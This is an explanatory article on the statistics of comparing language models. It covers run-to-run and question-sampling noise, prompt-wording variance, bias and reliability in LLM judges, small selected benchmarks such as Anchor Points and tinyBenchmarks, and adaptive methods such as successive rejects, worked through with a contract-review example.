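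To estimate question-sampling noise and run-to-run noise separately from a pilot, a tester needs at least two runs per item. With K runs per item, the variance of the item averages includes 1/K of the run-to-run variance, which the tester has to subtract. In Wang's test on MATH500 with five answers per item, skipping this subtraction made estimates of question-sampling noise typically wrong by 70%, even with 2,000 resampled items.

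Wang's evidence is limited to benchmarks that mark answers right or wrong, and the analysis doesn't adjust for clusters of related items. The pattern also depends on temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, run-to-run noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and question-sampling noise was larger at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

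Lowering the temperature can turn run-to-run noise into question-sampling noise, which reruns can't reduce. In an example of Miller's, a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, which gives a question-sampling variance of 1/12. At temperature zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so every question scores 0 or 1 and the variance rises to 1/4. Miller advises testers to leave the temperature alone unless they want to study the model at the new setting.

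### What ten answers per question buy

Miller's planning example is a test with 198 questions and a target of 80% power. The minimum detectable difference is 13.2 points if each model answers every question once, and 7.5 points if each answers every question ten times. (Miller again uses a variance that doesn't match his stated correlation. The matching variance gives about 12.8 and 6.8.) Unlimited answers per question would only lower the 7.5 to about 6.6, whereas asking 1,980 different questions once each would lower the 13.2 to 4.2.

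Adding new questions is better than rerunning old ones when it takes no more work, but in a pilot it usually takes more. Once an expert has read a contract and written down the notice period, checking nine more answers from the model takes seconds, while adding another contract means the expert has to read that one too.

Averaging also changes what the comparison measures. Wang imagines one model that is right 60% of the time on every true-or-false question and another that is right 61% of the time. Enough runs will prove that the second is better, though only slightly. But if users took a majority vote over many answers to each question, both models would be right on every question. The average over runs is the correct measure if a department will ask for one answer per contract, but if it plans to take a vote, it should score the votes instead.

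### How far identical runs drift apart

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) measures how much scores vary between runs for coding agents, which are models that edit and run software by themselves. It covers ten runs of each of six agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. An agent's score differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. The standard deviation between runs was above 1.5 points even at temperature zero. If each task varied as much on a smaller test, a standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks would become about 6 points on 30 tasks and 15 on five.

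*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a power analysis from that experiment, which found that about 9 runs are needed to detect a 2-point gain and about 36 to detect a 1-point gain. The usual formula gives those numbers if the run-to-run standard deviation is 1.5 points and the variation from sampling tasks is ignored. That many runs are enough to show that one agent is better on these 500 tasks, but not that it would be better on another 500.

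Other systems' scores vary less from run to run. *Jais 3* (2026) reports running its Arabic language model three times on each benchmark, and almost 90% of the results varied by less than a point. The exceptions were mostly on small tests, such as two with 100 and 180 questions.

A stable average can also hide unstable results on individual test cases. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, ran the same mid-range model five times on 32 test cases. The model passed 15 every time and failed one every time, but its result on the other 16 changed between runs. Its overall quality score still had a standard deviation of less than one point out of 100. The researchers had picked a model they expected to be inconsistent, so half is probably a high proportion. But a tester who saw only one run could not have told which passes were reliable.

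Repeating a question five times has become common in studies of chatbot behaviour, but it gives much less evidence than it seems to. In *The Dice Roll Method*, Żatuchin (2026) simulated studies that count how many brands a chatbot recommends. Each simulated study compared two conditions, such as gifts for a husband and gifts for a wife, using a single model and five answers per condition. The difference between conditions was large by the usual convention. When one answer was drawn from each condition, the first named more brands than the second 47 percentage points more often than it named fewer. A rank test detected this difference in only 15% to 19% of the simulated studies. Detecting it 80% of the time took 15 to 25 answers per condition, and detecting a medium-sized difference that often took 30 or more.

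These figures come from a corrected version of the paper. Żatuchin withdrew the first version's recommended numbers of runs, which rested on synthetic data. He is also affiliated with a company that sells a product based on the method. But the main point is easy to check without the brand data. If two models are each run five times on one contract, the standard exact test for two separate groups gives a significant result only when one model gets at least four more answers right than the other, and even that result would cover only one contract.

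### The wording of the prompt

A rerun uses the same prompt, so it can't reveal how much the score depends on the wording. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, treats each prompt as one draw from all the reasonable ways to phrase the same task. With N items and V prompts, the main parts of the variance of the average are:

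Item variance / N + prompt variance / V + item-by-prompt variance / (N × V)

The middle term doesn't contain N, so a larger test doesn't reduce it. Suppose rewording the department's instruction moves A's accuracy by a standard deviation of 3 points. On 30 contracts, this raises the standard error only from 7.3 to 7.9 points, because most of the error still comes from the choice of contracts. On 1,000 contracts, it raises the standard error from 1.3 to 3.3 points. An interval that leaves out this variation therefore understates the uncertainty by more as the test grows, since it narrows around the score for one wording.

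Messing showed this with 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. Three LLM judges scored the matches, each with five versions of the grading prompt, and Messing treated the average over all fifteen combinations as the true value. A 95% interval based on one judge and one prompt worked reasonably well with 100 matches, but with 2,000 matches it contained the true value only 78% of the time.

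The size of the prompt effect varies greatly between tasks. On MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings, and prompt effects made up 2.7% of the variance of the average score. On a safety benchmark, they made up less than 0.5%, while differences between judges made up 44%. Messing also tried a fifth MMLU prompt, which left out the instruction to answer with a letter. The models wrote long replies that the software cut off, and counting those replies as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance to 70%. Messing excluded that prompt because it changed the answer format, which is reasonable in a study of wording. But a tester with only one prompt might leave out the same instruction and blame the model for the wrong answers.

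Whether wording counts as noise depends on the claim. If the department will use this exact prompt, it only needs to know how A and B perform with it. But a claim that A is the better model in general has to hold across prompts. Wording changes the gap between the models only if it helps or hurts one more than the other, and only a test with several prompts can show whether it does.

A small test is also an unreliable way to choose a prompt. Arawjo wrote eight prompts for a small model that sorts support tickets and ran them all on 120 tickets. He then repeatedly drew 20 of the tickets at random. In 43% of the draws, the prompt that scored highest on the 20 tickets was not the best one on the full set.

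The software that gives a model its instructions and tools can matter as much as the prompt. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks for agents, the published intervals reflect only the variation between repeated trials of the same tasks. Such intervals are a lower limit on the uncertainty. The published ones don't overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking. When Messing recalculated the intervals to include the choice of tasks and of this software, they overlapped for all 16 pairs.

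### Why more items can't cancel a judge's preference

A model's answer about a notice period can be marked right or wrong. If the department also wants summaries of contract disputes, it might have an LLM judge score each one from 0 to 5, and those scores may depend on the judge as well as the summary. Education researchers face a similar problem when several examiners mark essays. They analyse it with generalizability theory, which splits the variance of the scores by source.

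Call each model with its prompt a system. A score is then the sum of an overall average, an effect for the system, one for the item, one for the judge, and effects for their combinations. In a comparison of two systems on the same items with the same judges, several of these cancel. A difficult dispute lowers both systems' scores, and so does a harsh judge. Four sources of error remain:

σ²(error) = σ²(si)/nᵢ + σ²(sj)/nⱼ + σ²(sij)/(nᵢnⱼ) + σ²(e)/(nᵢnⱼnᵣ)

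Here nᵢ is the number of items, nⱼ the number of judges and nᵣ the number of times each judge scores each answer. The system-by-item term, σ²(si), is large if A does better on some disputes and B on others. The system-by-judge term, σ²(sj), is large if some judges consistently favour A and others B. The third term covers preferences that a judge shows only on particular items, and the last covers random variation between repeated scores.

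The generalizability coefficient compares real differences between systems, σ²(s), with this error:

Eρ² = σ²(s) / [σ²(s) + σ²(error)]

The coefficient runs from 0 to 1, and 0.8 is a conventional minimum. With one judge, adding items shrinks every error term except σ²(sj), so the coefficient cannot exceed σ²(s) / [σ²(s) + σ²(sj)]. If the judge gives long answers an extra 0.3 points and A writes long summaries, A gets that bonus on every summary. Averaging over more summaries measures the bonus more precisely but doesn't remove it.

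*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measured how low this ceiling is. The main study scored 42 systems (14 models with three prompts each) on items from three public benchmarks. Nine LLM judges scored every answer three times from 0 to 5. A fourth set contained items Anand had chosen because they separated systems well. At first, 99.8% of the repeated scores were exact copies, because the service was returning stored replies instead of running the judge again. Any study of run-to-run noise has to rule out this problem.

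Three of the nine judges were there for comparison: a deliberately weak one, an older one, and a copy of another judge from a different provider. Anand treats the other six, all current models, as the main panel. The table gives the ceiling for a single judge, and the number of judges needed to reach 0.8 with 30 items and three scores per answer:

| Items from | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed | Ceiling, all nine judges | Judges needed |
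|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.798 | 5 | 0.600 | 25 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.829 | 3 | 0.706 | 7 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.918 | 1 | 0.792 | 2 |
| Anand's selected set | 0.929 | 1 | 0.746 | 2 |

With current judges, a single judge falls short of 0.8 only on MT-Bench, where the 95% interval (0.68 to 0.87) includes that threshold. The algebra implies that a ceiling exists, but its height depends on which judges a tester would accept and on the instructions those judges receive. When judges scored MT-Bench answers using that benchmark's own template, a 1-to-10 scale and reference answers, the ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798 on matched material, and the number of judges needed fell from 18 to 3.

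The coefficient also depends on how much the systems differ, because any judge can tell a very good system from a very bad one. When Anand kept only the ten strongest models, differences between systems fell to 2% to 4% of the variance on three of the four item sets. Żatuchin's brand data show the same effect. With five runs, the coefficient was 0.96 for telling apart 250 different questions and 0.27 for telling apart five versions of one question.

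The minimum detectable difference is easier for a buyer to use. With 30 items, one judge and one run, it was 0.63 points out of 5 on MT-Bench and between 0.58 and 1.24 across the four sets, based on all nine judges. Anand calculates it as 1.96 × √(2σ²(error)), which is the threshold for significance, so an 80% chance of detecting a difference again requires a true gap about 1.4 times as large.

Anand found 17 papers that reported an improvement on MT-Bench. The median improvement was 0.17 points on the 0-to-5 scale, less than a third of the 0.54 points that is the smallest difference MT-Bench's full set of 80 questions can detect. All 17 improvements were below that threshold. The papers used their own judges and instructions, so the comparison doesn't prove that any particular gain was false.

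A tester with a fixed budget should therefore add more judges before collecting repeated scores. For 120 judgments per system on MT-Bench, Anand's best design used 30 items and four judges, each scoring every item once. Using human judges does not avoid the problem. On a set of news summaries that both people and models had scored, experts disagreed about which systems were better several times more than LLM judges did, relative to the real differences between systems, and crowd workers disagreed even more.

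### Asking which answer is better

A judge can pick the better of two answers instead of scoring each one. Anand tested this format with 12 systems, 24 items and four judges. The judges compared each system's answers with GPT-4o-mini's and saw every pair in both orders. The ceiling for a single judge rose to 0.986, with a 95% interval of 0.934 to 1.000. Judges who disagree about whether an answer deserves a 3 or a 4 apparently still agree on which of two answers is better.

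The order in which answers are shown introduces position bias. Systems won 8.6 percentage points more often when their answers came first, and for one system the advantage was 25 points. Because the advantage differs between systems, a tester can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. Showing every pair in both orders and averaging the results removes the bias but doubles the number of comparisons.

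Even when one judge compares each pair of answers in both orders, a small test can detect only large differences. The minimum detectable difference was 19.1 points of win rate with 30 items, 10.1 with 500 and 9.8 with 805. The median gain in 53 published comparisons was 7.0 points, and 70% of the gains were smaller than the minimum detectable difference for a test of the usual size.

The formula suggests that the judge is still the main obstacle to measuring a 7-point effect, although Anand attributes the difficulty to the effect being small for a test of a few hundred items. The remaining system-by-judge variance is 0.0011, which by itself gives 1.96 × √(2 × 0.0011), or about 9 points, however many items the test has. The coefficient is high mainly because the systems' win rates varied so widely, from 10% to 87%. A buyer choosing between two similar models would still need more than one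 judge.

### When judges agree with people and are still wrong

A high coefficient means that similar judges would reach the same result, but they could all share a bias. On the news summaries, going from one judge and 10 items to nine judges and 50 items raised the coefficient from 0.71 to 0.96, but raised the correlation between the judges' ranking and the experts' only from 0.60 to 0.71.

Researchers usually check the judge by having people score a sample of the answers. If the judge's scores agree closely with the human ones, they run their statistics on the judge's scores alone. Arawjo simulated this practice with biased judges and conditions that were equally good. On 1-to-5 ratings, false positives were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers call "almost perfect". The false positive rate returned to the normal 5% only when agreement was above 0.99.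 For right-or-wrong scores, higher agreement reduced the risk, but a judge with an agreement of 0.81 (measured by Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance) still gave false positives about 37% of the time.

This seems backwards, but random errors may explain it. A judge that makes many random errors agrees with people less often, and those errors also hide any small bias towards one condition. A consistent judge agrees with people more often, but with less noise to hide it, even a small bias can produce a statistically significant difference.

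Arawjo also gives a real case, in which students learning English had written 860 essays on four topics. Trained raters' scores showed no significant difference between the topics (p = 0.47). Six language models from different companies scored the same essays, and their average had an agreement of 0.66 with human scores on a random sample, which counts as "substantial". But the models' scores did differ significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), because the models scored essays on one topic 0.15 points too high on average. Averaging the six models' scores didn't prevent this, because averaging removes only the preferences that the models don't share.

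Prediction-powered inference corrects for such errors. It uses the judge's scores on many answers and a person's scores on a small random sample:

Corrected average = judge's average on the large set + average of (human score − judge's score) on the sample

Suppose an LLM judge passes 85% of A's answers on 1,000 contracts. An employee and the judge both mark a separate random sample of 50. The judge passes 43. The employee rejects four of those and accepts one that the judge failed, so the employee passes 40. The average correction is −3/50, or −6 points, so the estimate of A's accuracy is 79%.

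The standard error combines the uncertainty from both sets. The judge's average contributes a variance of 0.85 × 0.15 / 1,000 = 0.00013, and the correction contributes (5/50 − 0.06²) / 50 = 0.00193. Together they give a standard error of 4.5 points. The employee's 50 marks alone would give 5.7 points, so adding the judge's scores improves precision about as much as 28 extra human labels would. Treating the judge's 1,000 scores as correct would give a standard error of 1.1 points around an estimate that is probably too high.

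To compare A with B, the employee has to mark both models' answers to the same sampled contracts. The correction then accounts for any bias the judge has toward either model. In the essay study, 30 human scores per topic were enough to make the false finding non-significant (p = 0.31). Across 300 random selections of essays to label, the corrected test gave a significant result 5% of the time.

How much the judge adds depends on ρ, the correlation between its scores and the human ones. For n human labels among N answers that the judge has scored, the equivalent number of human labels is:

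Effective labels = n / [1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)]

With ρ² = 0.4, 30 human labels among 300 answers give about as much precision as 47 would without the judge, and 15 among 50 give about as much as 21. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and at least 30 human labels per condition, and he considers a judge with a ρ² below 0.2 not worth using. His software's minimum of 15 applies to these labels too, because with very few of them the corrected result can be less accurate than the human scores alone.

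The sample must be random, and nobody may use it to improve the judge's instructions, because that would make the judge look better than it is. If the judge and the employee agree on all 30 answers, the method applies no correction, even though, by the rule of three, they could still disagree on almost 10% of the rest. For a pilot of 30 contracts, the department should mark every answer by hand. The judge becomes useful when there are hundreds more answers that nobody has time to read.

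## Can a few carefully chosen examples replace a large test?

The calculations so far assume that a test's questions are drawn at random, but they can also be chosen deliberately. Many questions in a large benchmark are redundant, because a model that answers one correctly will usually answer certain others correctly too. Researchers who know which questions go together can run a new model on a few representative questions and predict its score on the rest.

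Developers want to test with fewer examples because full tests are expensive and they run them often, for example to check a model during training. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) cites a cost of over $10,000 to run one model on HELM, a large collection of tests. Most methods for choosing the examples start with the results of source models, which have already answered every question in the benchmark. These results show which questions models tend to get right or wrong together.

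### Anchor Points

Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2023), in *Anchor Points*, use the source models' confidence, meaning the probability that each model gives to the correct answer. Their method works like this:

1. Run at least ten source models on the whole benchmark and record each model's confidence on every item.
2. Convert each confidence p to log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], so that the values are no longer squeezed between 0 and 1.
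3. For every two items, calculate the correlation of these values across the source models. It is high if the models that are confident on one item are also confident on the other.
4. Choose a few items, the anchor points, so that the remaining items correlate as strongly as possible with their nearest anchor point.
5. Give each anchor point a weight equal to the share of the benchmark that it represents.
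6. Run the new model on the anchor points only, and take the weighted average of its confidence in the correct answers.

Suppose three anchor points represent 50%, 30% and 20% of a benchmark, and a new model's confidence on them is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. Its score is 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.04 = 0.67. The score is meant for ranking models and doesn't estimate their accuracy.

Vivek and colleagues tried this on six language-understanding tasks with 87 combinations of models and prompts. They used ten combinations as sources and ranked the other 77 using one to thirty items. They compared each ranking with the full test's ranking using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Averaged over the test sizes, tau was 0.61 for anchor points, 0.53 for random items, and 0.33 for items chosen by the similarity of their text, using a general-purpose language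 model.

Small sets of carefully chosen examples are meant to give developers a cheaper signal between full tests, not to replace large benchmarks. The benefit levels off at around 100 items, and the correlations among source models don't hold for every new model.

### tinyBenchmarks and item response theory

The tinyBenchmarks method, published a few months later, borrows item response theory from educational testing. Exam designers use this theory to estimate a student's ability from questions of different difficulty. Here the students are language models, and the chance that a model answers an item correctly is:

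P(correct) = 1 / [1 + exp(−αθ + β)]

θ is the model's ability, β is the item's difficulty, and α describes how strongly success on the item depends on ability. If α is 1 and β is 0, a model with an ability of 0 has a 50% chance and a model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance. Raising β to 2 lowers those chances to 12% and 27%. If α is 3 and β is 0, the stronger model's chance rises to 95% while the weaker one's stays at 50%, so the item separates them better. In practice, θ and α are each lists of several numbers, which lets one item depend on mathematical skill and another on legal knowledge.

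Maia Polo and colleagues first estimate α and β for every item from the source models' results. They group items with similar values, pick the item nearest the centre of each group and weight it by the group's size. A new model answers only the selected items. The analyst finds the ability θ that makes its results most probable, then uses the formula to predict its results on every item it hasn't seen. The final estimate combines two figures:

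Estimate = λ × weighted score on the selected items + (1 − λ) × score predicted by the formula

λ = b² / (v + b²)

Here v is the variance of the weighted score, and b is the formula's typical error on models not used to fit it. If individual scores have a variance of 0.2, the method's default setting gives v = 0.2/(4n) for n items. If b is 2 points, λ is 0.44 for 100 items but only 0.07 for ten. The accuracy of a ten-item estimate therefore depends almost entirely on how well the formula fits the new model.

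The researchers collected results for 395 models from a public leaderboard and used three quarters of the models to choose a small set of questions. With 100 of MMLU's 14,000 questions, their estimates of the other models' full MMLU scores were off by about 2 points on average, and almost never by more than 4. The error was similar when they tested on the most recent models. They expect larger errors for models that fail easy questions but answer hard ones, or that are much more capable than the models used to choose the questions, so they recommend periodically choosing new questions using newer models.

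An average error of 2 points can still put two models in the wrong order. If the errors for the two models are independent and follow a bell curve, a model that is 3 points better will score lower about one time in five. If the selected items inflate both models' scores by the same amount, the order will be correct. The average error doesn't show whether the errors are independent or shared.

### How far apart do two models have to be?

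Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, tested whether small tests rank models in the same order as the full benchmark. They grouped pairs of models by the gap between their full-benchmark scores, in bands half a point wide, and counted how often the small test put the better model first in each band. The minimum detectable ability difference (MDAD) is the smallest gap at which it did so at least 80% of the time. They took the 80% from the convention for statistical power, but an MDAD only concerns whether the small test gets the order right, not whether it proves a difference between the models.

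They compared Anchor Points, tinyBenchmarks, two other selection methods and two kinds of random sampling. In each of 50 trials, they randomly split the benchmark's items in half and the models into 300 sources and 50 targets. Even the best method had clear limits with ten items:

| Benchmark | Items | Models with full results | Range of accuracies | Smallest gap reliably ranked with 10 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
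| MMLU | 10,631 | 366 | 27% to 76% | 3 points |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 12,032 | 447 | 10% to 59% | 3.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) | 5,761 | 409 | 25% to 75% | 6 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 448 | 420 | 21% to 45% | 6.5 |

Anchor Points did much better than the other methods on very small tests. With ten MMLU questions, tinyBenchmarks needed a gap of 12.5 points and random sampling needed 20. Part of the difference probably comes from ties, which count as failures under this definition. If two models are 70% and 50% accurate and their answers are independent, they will tie on about 12% of ten-question tests. Anchor Points rarely produces a tie because it averages confidences.

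The advantage of selection shrinks quickly as items are added. On MMLU-Pro, the MDAD for 50 items was 4.1 points with Anchor Points, 5.4 with tinyBenchmarks and 6.3 with random sampling. For 100 items, it was 3.6 with Anchor Points, 3.8 with tinyBenchmarks and 4.4 with random sampling. From about 250 items, random sampling did as well as the selection methods, and every method could reliably rank models 2 points apart. At 1,000 items, Anchor Points was the worst method. Nearly half of its groups contained a single item, while the largest tenth of the groups covered half of the benchmark, so a small number of items had much of the weight in the score.

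Adding source models helped little. Going from 10 to 50 improved Anchor Points on BIG-Bench Hard and GPQA, but after that, even a slightly larger test helped more than hundreds of extra source models. The selected items also predicted how models ranked on new questions of the same kind. When Yauney and colleagues chose items from one half of a benchmark and used them to predict the order of models on the other half, the MDAD rose by at most half a point on the three larger benchmarks.

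A buyer often has to choose among models of about the same size and cost, which tend to score similarly. Yauney and colleagues examined this case on MMLU-Pro with 32 models trained to follow instructions, each with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Most scored between 27% and 40%. With 25 items, every method had an MDAD of at least 5 points, and 51% of the pairs differed by no more than that. Even with 1,000 items, 21% of the pairs were too close to rank reliably.

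### Why a high rank correlation can hide this

Earlier studies mostly judged small tests by their average error or by Kendall's tau, which counts every pair of models equally:

τ = 1 − 2 × (pairs in the wrong order) / (all pairs)

Suppose a leaderboard has twenty models in ten pairs. The two models in each pair are one point apart, and different pairs are far apart. A small test that always ranks models from different pairs correctly, but does no better than chance within a pair, will get about 5 of the 190 comparisons wrong. Its tau is high, about 0.95, but it doesn't help a buyer choose between the top two models.

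Tau also depends on how widely the models' scores are spread. With ten items chosen by Anchor Points, tau was 0.73 on BIG-Bench Hard and 0.43 on GPQA, although the test could reliably separate models about 6 points apart on both benchmarks. Scores span 50 points on BIG-Bench Hard but only 24 on GPQA, so a larger share of the model pairs on GPQA are too close for the test to rank reliably.

Ten well-chosen items can still separate very unequal models, and Yauney and colleagues accept that ten chosen by Anchor Points or tinyBenchmarks can be enough for a general sense of how well a model performs. When they compared models of about 7 billion parameters with models of about 70 billion, fewer than 7% of the pairs were too close for a 100-item test to rank reliably, compared with about a third of the pairs within either size group. A very small selected test can therefore rule out the weakest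 candidates, but the two or three that remain will usually be too close for it to rank reliably.

### Do the selected items work for newer models?

People usually want to test a new model because they hope it is better than the old ones. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, allowing each method 50 items per new model. First they picked the source models at random, so that the new models resembled them. Then they used the worse half of the models as sources and the top 30% as new models. The table gives the average error in the predicted score:

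| Method | New models similar to the sources | New models stronger than the sources |
|---|---|---|
| Random items, plain average | 4.8 points | 4.6 points |
| Random items, regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Anchor Points, weighted | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| tinyBenchmarks, combined estimate | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Random items, corrected average | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The regression learns from the source models how results on the 50 items relate to the full score. For models similar to the source models, it reduced the error by more than a third even when the items had not been carefully chosen, so most of the benefit seems to come from the prediction step. For stronger models, its error was nearly three times that of a plain average, because it had only learned to reproduce the scores of weaker models.

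The corrected average, called AIPW, is more reliable because it starts from the new model's own results and uses the source models only to estimate whether the random items were unusually easy or hard. Suppose a new model gets 80% of its 50 items right, and a regression on the source models' answers predicts 82% on those items but 77% on the rest of the benchmark. The sample was therefore about 5 points too easy, and the corrected estimate is about 75%. This is the same idea as prediction-powered inference, with the source models in place of the LLM judge. If the new model resembles none of the sources, the predictions carry little information, so the correction is small and the estimate stays close to the plain average.

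Zhang, Dorner and Hardt conclude that no method beats a plain random sample twice as large. Their averages support this for stronger models, where 100 random items gave an error of 3.1 points and the best method with 50 items gave 4.0. For similar models, however, regression on 50 items had a smaller average error (2.9 points) than a plain average over 100 items (3.3).

Work from 2026 has improved the methods but has not removed this weakness. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, choose items that are highly informative about the total score but overlap little with one another. Their regression also accounts for which pairs of items a model gets right. With 30 source models and 5% of each benchmark's items, it beat Anchor Points and tinyBenchmarks on tests marked right or wrong. But it tended to predict too low a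 score for the best models and too high a score for the worst. They warn against using the selected items on models much better or worse than the sources, because such models may pass or fail all of them. For stronger models, they too found that the corrected average worked best.

Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Coresets Before Score Sets*, tested more recent models and avoided using their scores to choose items. They ran 18 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on more than 61,000 items from 35 benchmarks. A language model converted each item's text and reference answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The method then picks a set of items A that makes this total as large as possible:

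f(A) = sum over all items of the similarity to the closest item in A

The total is high when every item in the collection closely matches a selected one. With 70 to 200 selected items, the predicted scores were closer to the full results than those from twelve other methods. Item response theory did poorly because 18 source models were too few to give stable estimates.

This seems to contradict the finding by Vivek and colleagues that choosing by text similarity was worse than choosing at random. The results probably differ because Vivek and colleagues selected items within one narrow task, whereas Yao and colleagues selected across 35 benchmarks, where the text shows whether an item is about mathematics, coding or general knowledge. Two hundred items spread over 35 benchmarks average fewer than six each, so the result concerns broad averages. Yao and colleagues also checked the method on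 a random third of the same 18 models, which doesn't test whether it would work for a stronger generation.

Anchor Points has also worked on models that process audio. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) used 12 such models to choose the items and six others to check them. Anchor Points was the best method for tests of up to 30 items, and its scores on ten items correlated at 0.80 with the full results. Again, the models used for checking came from the same pool as those used to choose the items. *Consistent and Distinctive* (2026), which selects items by text similarity and covers 66 models, repeats the warning that predictions get worse for the strongest models. A tester with a clearly stronger model should therefore draw items at random and, if source results are available, use the corrected average.

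### What if there is no large benchmark to choose from?

The purchasing department can't use Anchor Points or tinyBenchmarks on its contracts. Both methods need a large set of items with known answers and many models that have already answered all of them. The department has five marked contracts and three models. If it marked thousands of contracts and ran dozens of models on them to find the ten most informative, it would already have the large test that the ten were supposed to replace.

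A team choosing a model could download a ready-made selection of MMLU questions, but that would only predict each model's MMLU score, which the model's maker has often already published. These selections mainly reduce testing for developers, who run the same benchmarks on hundreds of unfinished versions of a model.

Choosing examples by their text needs no source models, so the department could sort its unmarked contracts by type or supplier and sample from every group. Drawing contracts at random within each group and weighting each group by its share of the archive would keep the result representative. If the department instead picks the contracts that look most typical, the usual confidence intervals no longer apply.

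### Borrowing strength across topics

A test can also be reasonably large overall but have few items on each topic. Suppose the department has marked 400 contracts, ten of each of 40 types, and wants to know A's accuracy on leases. Ten leases are too few to give a precise estimate by themselves, but A's results on the other 390 contracts give some idea of its likely accuracy on leases.

Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, combine the two sources of information with an empirical Bayes estimator. It works like a Bayesian analysis, except that the analyst estimates the prior from the data instead of choosing it beforehand. For each topic:

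Estimate = w × observed accuracy + (1 − w) × predicted accuracy

w = A / (A + σ²)

The predicted accuracy comes from a regression fitted across all topics. σ² is the variance of a topic's observed accuracy, which is large when the topic has few items. A (here a number, not the model) measures how far the topics' true accuracies typically lie from their predictions. The analyst estimates A by averaging (observed − predicted)² − σ² over all topics, and sets it to zero if the average is negative. This is the same shrinkage used earlier for the winner's score, except that each topic moves towards its own prediction instead of a common average.

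Suppose model A gets six of the ten leases right and the regression predicts 80%. Predictions are typically off by 10 points, so A in the formula is 0.1², or 0.01. The variance σ² is 0.6 × 0.4 / 10 = 0.024. The observed accuracy gets a weight of 0.01/0.034, or 29%, and the estimate is 74%. If the model had got 30 of 50 leases right, the weight would be 68% and the estimate 66%.

Fogliato and colleagues tried this with four small language models on a range of question-answering benchmarks, each with 40 to more than 200 groups of questions. They treated accuracy on each full data set as the truth and drew small samples 1,000 times. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the method's mean squared error was on average 30% lower than that of the observed accuracy alone and 20% lower than that of the regression alone. Its confidence intervals were about 20% narrower than the usual ones, and in most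 cases they contained the true accuracy at least 90% of the time.

The gain is modest. When every topic had exactly ten items, the median reduction in mean squared error across the benchmarks was 19%, about what two or three more items per topic would achieve. With 50 items per topic, it was 14%. On one set of text-generation tasks, where most topics already had plenty of items, the error was 60% higher than that of the observed accuracy, though both errors were small.

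The regression used the text of the questions, the models' confidence and the identity of each model. The text contributed little, and the predictions for a given model hardly varied across topics. The department could therefore get much of the benefit by using A's overall accuracy as the prediction for every type of contract. It should calculate σ² from the predicted accuracy, though, because the textbook formula gives zero for an observed score of 100%, which would then get all the weight.

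The estimator reduces the average error over all the topics, and its intervals are guaranteed 95% coverage only on average. If A is unusually bad at leases, the method will pull its lease score up towards the prediction and make the problem look smaller. A department that mainly cares about leases should mark more lease examples.

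## Can testing be concentrated on the models still in contention?

A well-chosen set of items shortens the test for every model by the same amount. A department with several candidates can also save work by testing some models less than others. If model D has failed on 16 of its first 30 contracts and model A on five, testing D on more contracts will improve the estimate of its accuracy but will hardly affect which model the department buys.

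Statisticians call this problem best-arm identification, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler has a limited number of pulls to find which of several machines pays the most on average. Here each model is an arm, each pull runs that model on one item, and the score is the payout. Only the final choice matters, not the winnings along the way. Bechhofer's method gives every option the same number of trials, whereas a bandit method uses the results so far to decide which model to test next.

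### Four models and 190 answers

One of the simplest methods is successive rejects, which dates from 2010. Khair and Komiyama (2026), in *Rethinking Successive Rejects Algorithms*, describe how it works. The tester fixes the total number of answers, T, in advance. At each stage, all the surviving models answer the same number of new items, and the one with the lowest average over all its items so far drops out. When s models are left, the next one drops out once each has answered this many items in total:

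Items per surviving model = T / (s × L)

L = 1/2 + (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K)

K is the number of models at the start. For four models L is 19/12, so a budget of 190 answers gives 30 items each before the first model drops out, 40 before the second and 60 before the final choice. With invented results, the test might go like this:

| Models left | New contracts for each | Answers used | Right so far | Drops out |
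|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 30 | 120 | A 25, B 22, C 20, D 14 | D |
| A, B, C | 10 | 30 | A 33, B 30, C 25 | C |
| A, B | 20 | 40 | A 49, B 44 | B |

Testing all four models on 60 contracts would take 240 answers, so the method saves 50 answers, or about a fifth. If the department instead divided the 190 answers equally, each model would get about 47 contracts. If A is again 10 points more accurate than B and they disagree on 20% of contracts, A beats B about 94% of the time on 47 contracts and 96% on 60.

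That is a small gain, but it grows with the number of candidates. Compared with giving every model as many items as the finalists, successive rejects saves about half the answers with ten models and 81% with forty. However, the early decisions then rest on few answers. If the finalists answer 60 contracts, the first of forty models drops out after only three. The risk to the best model is limited, because it drops out at that stage only if none of the other 39 has a lower score.

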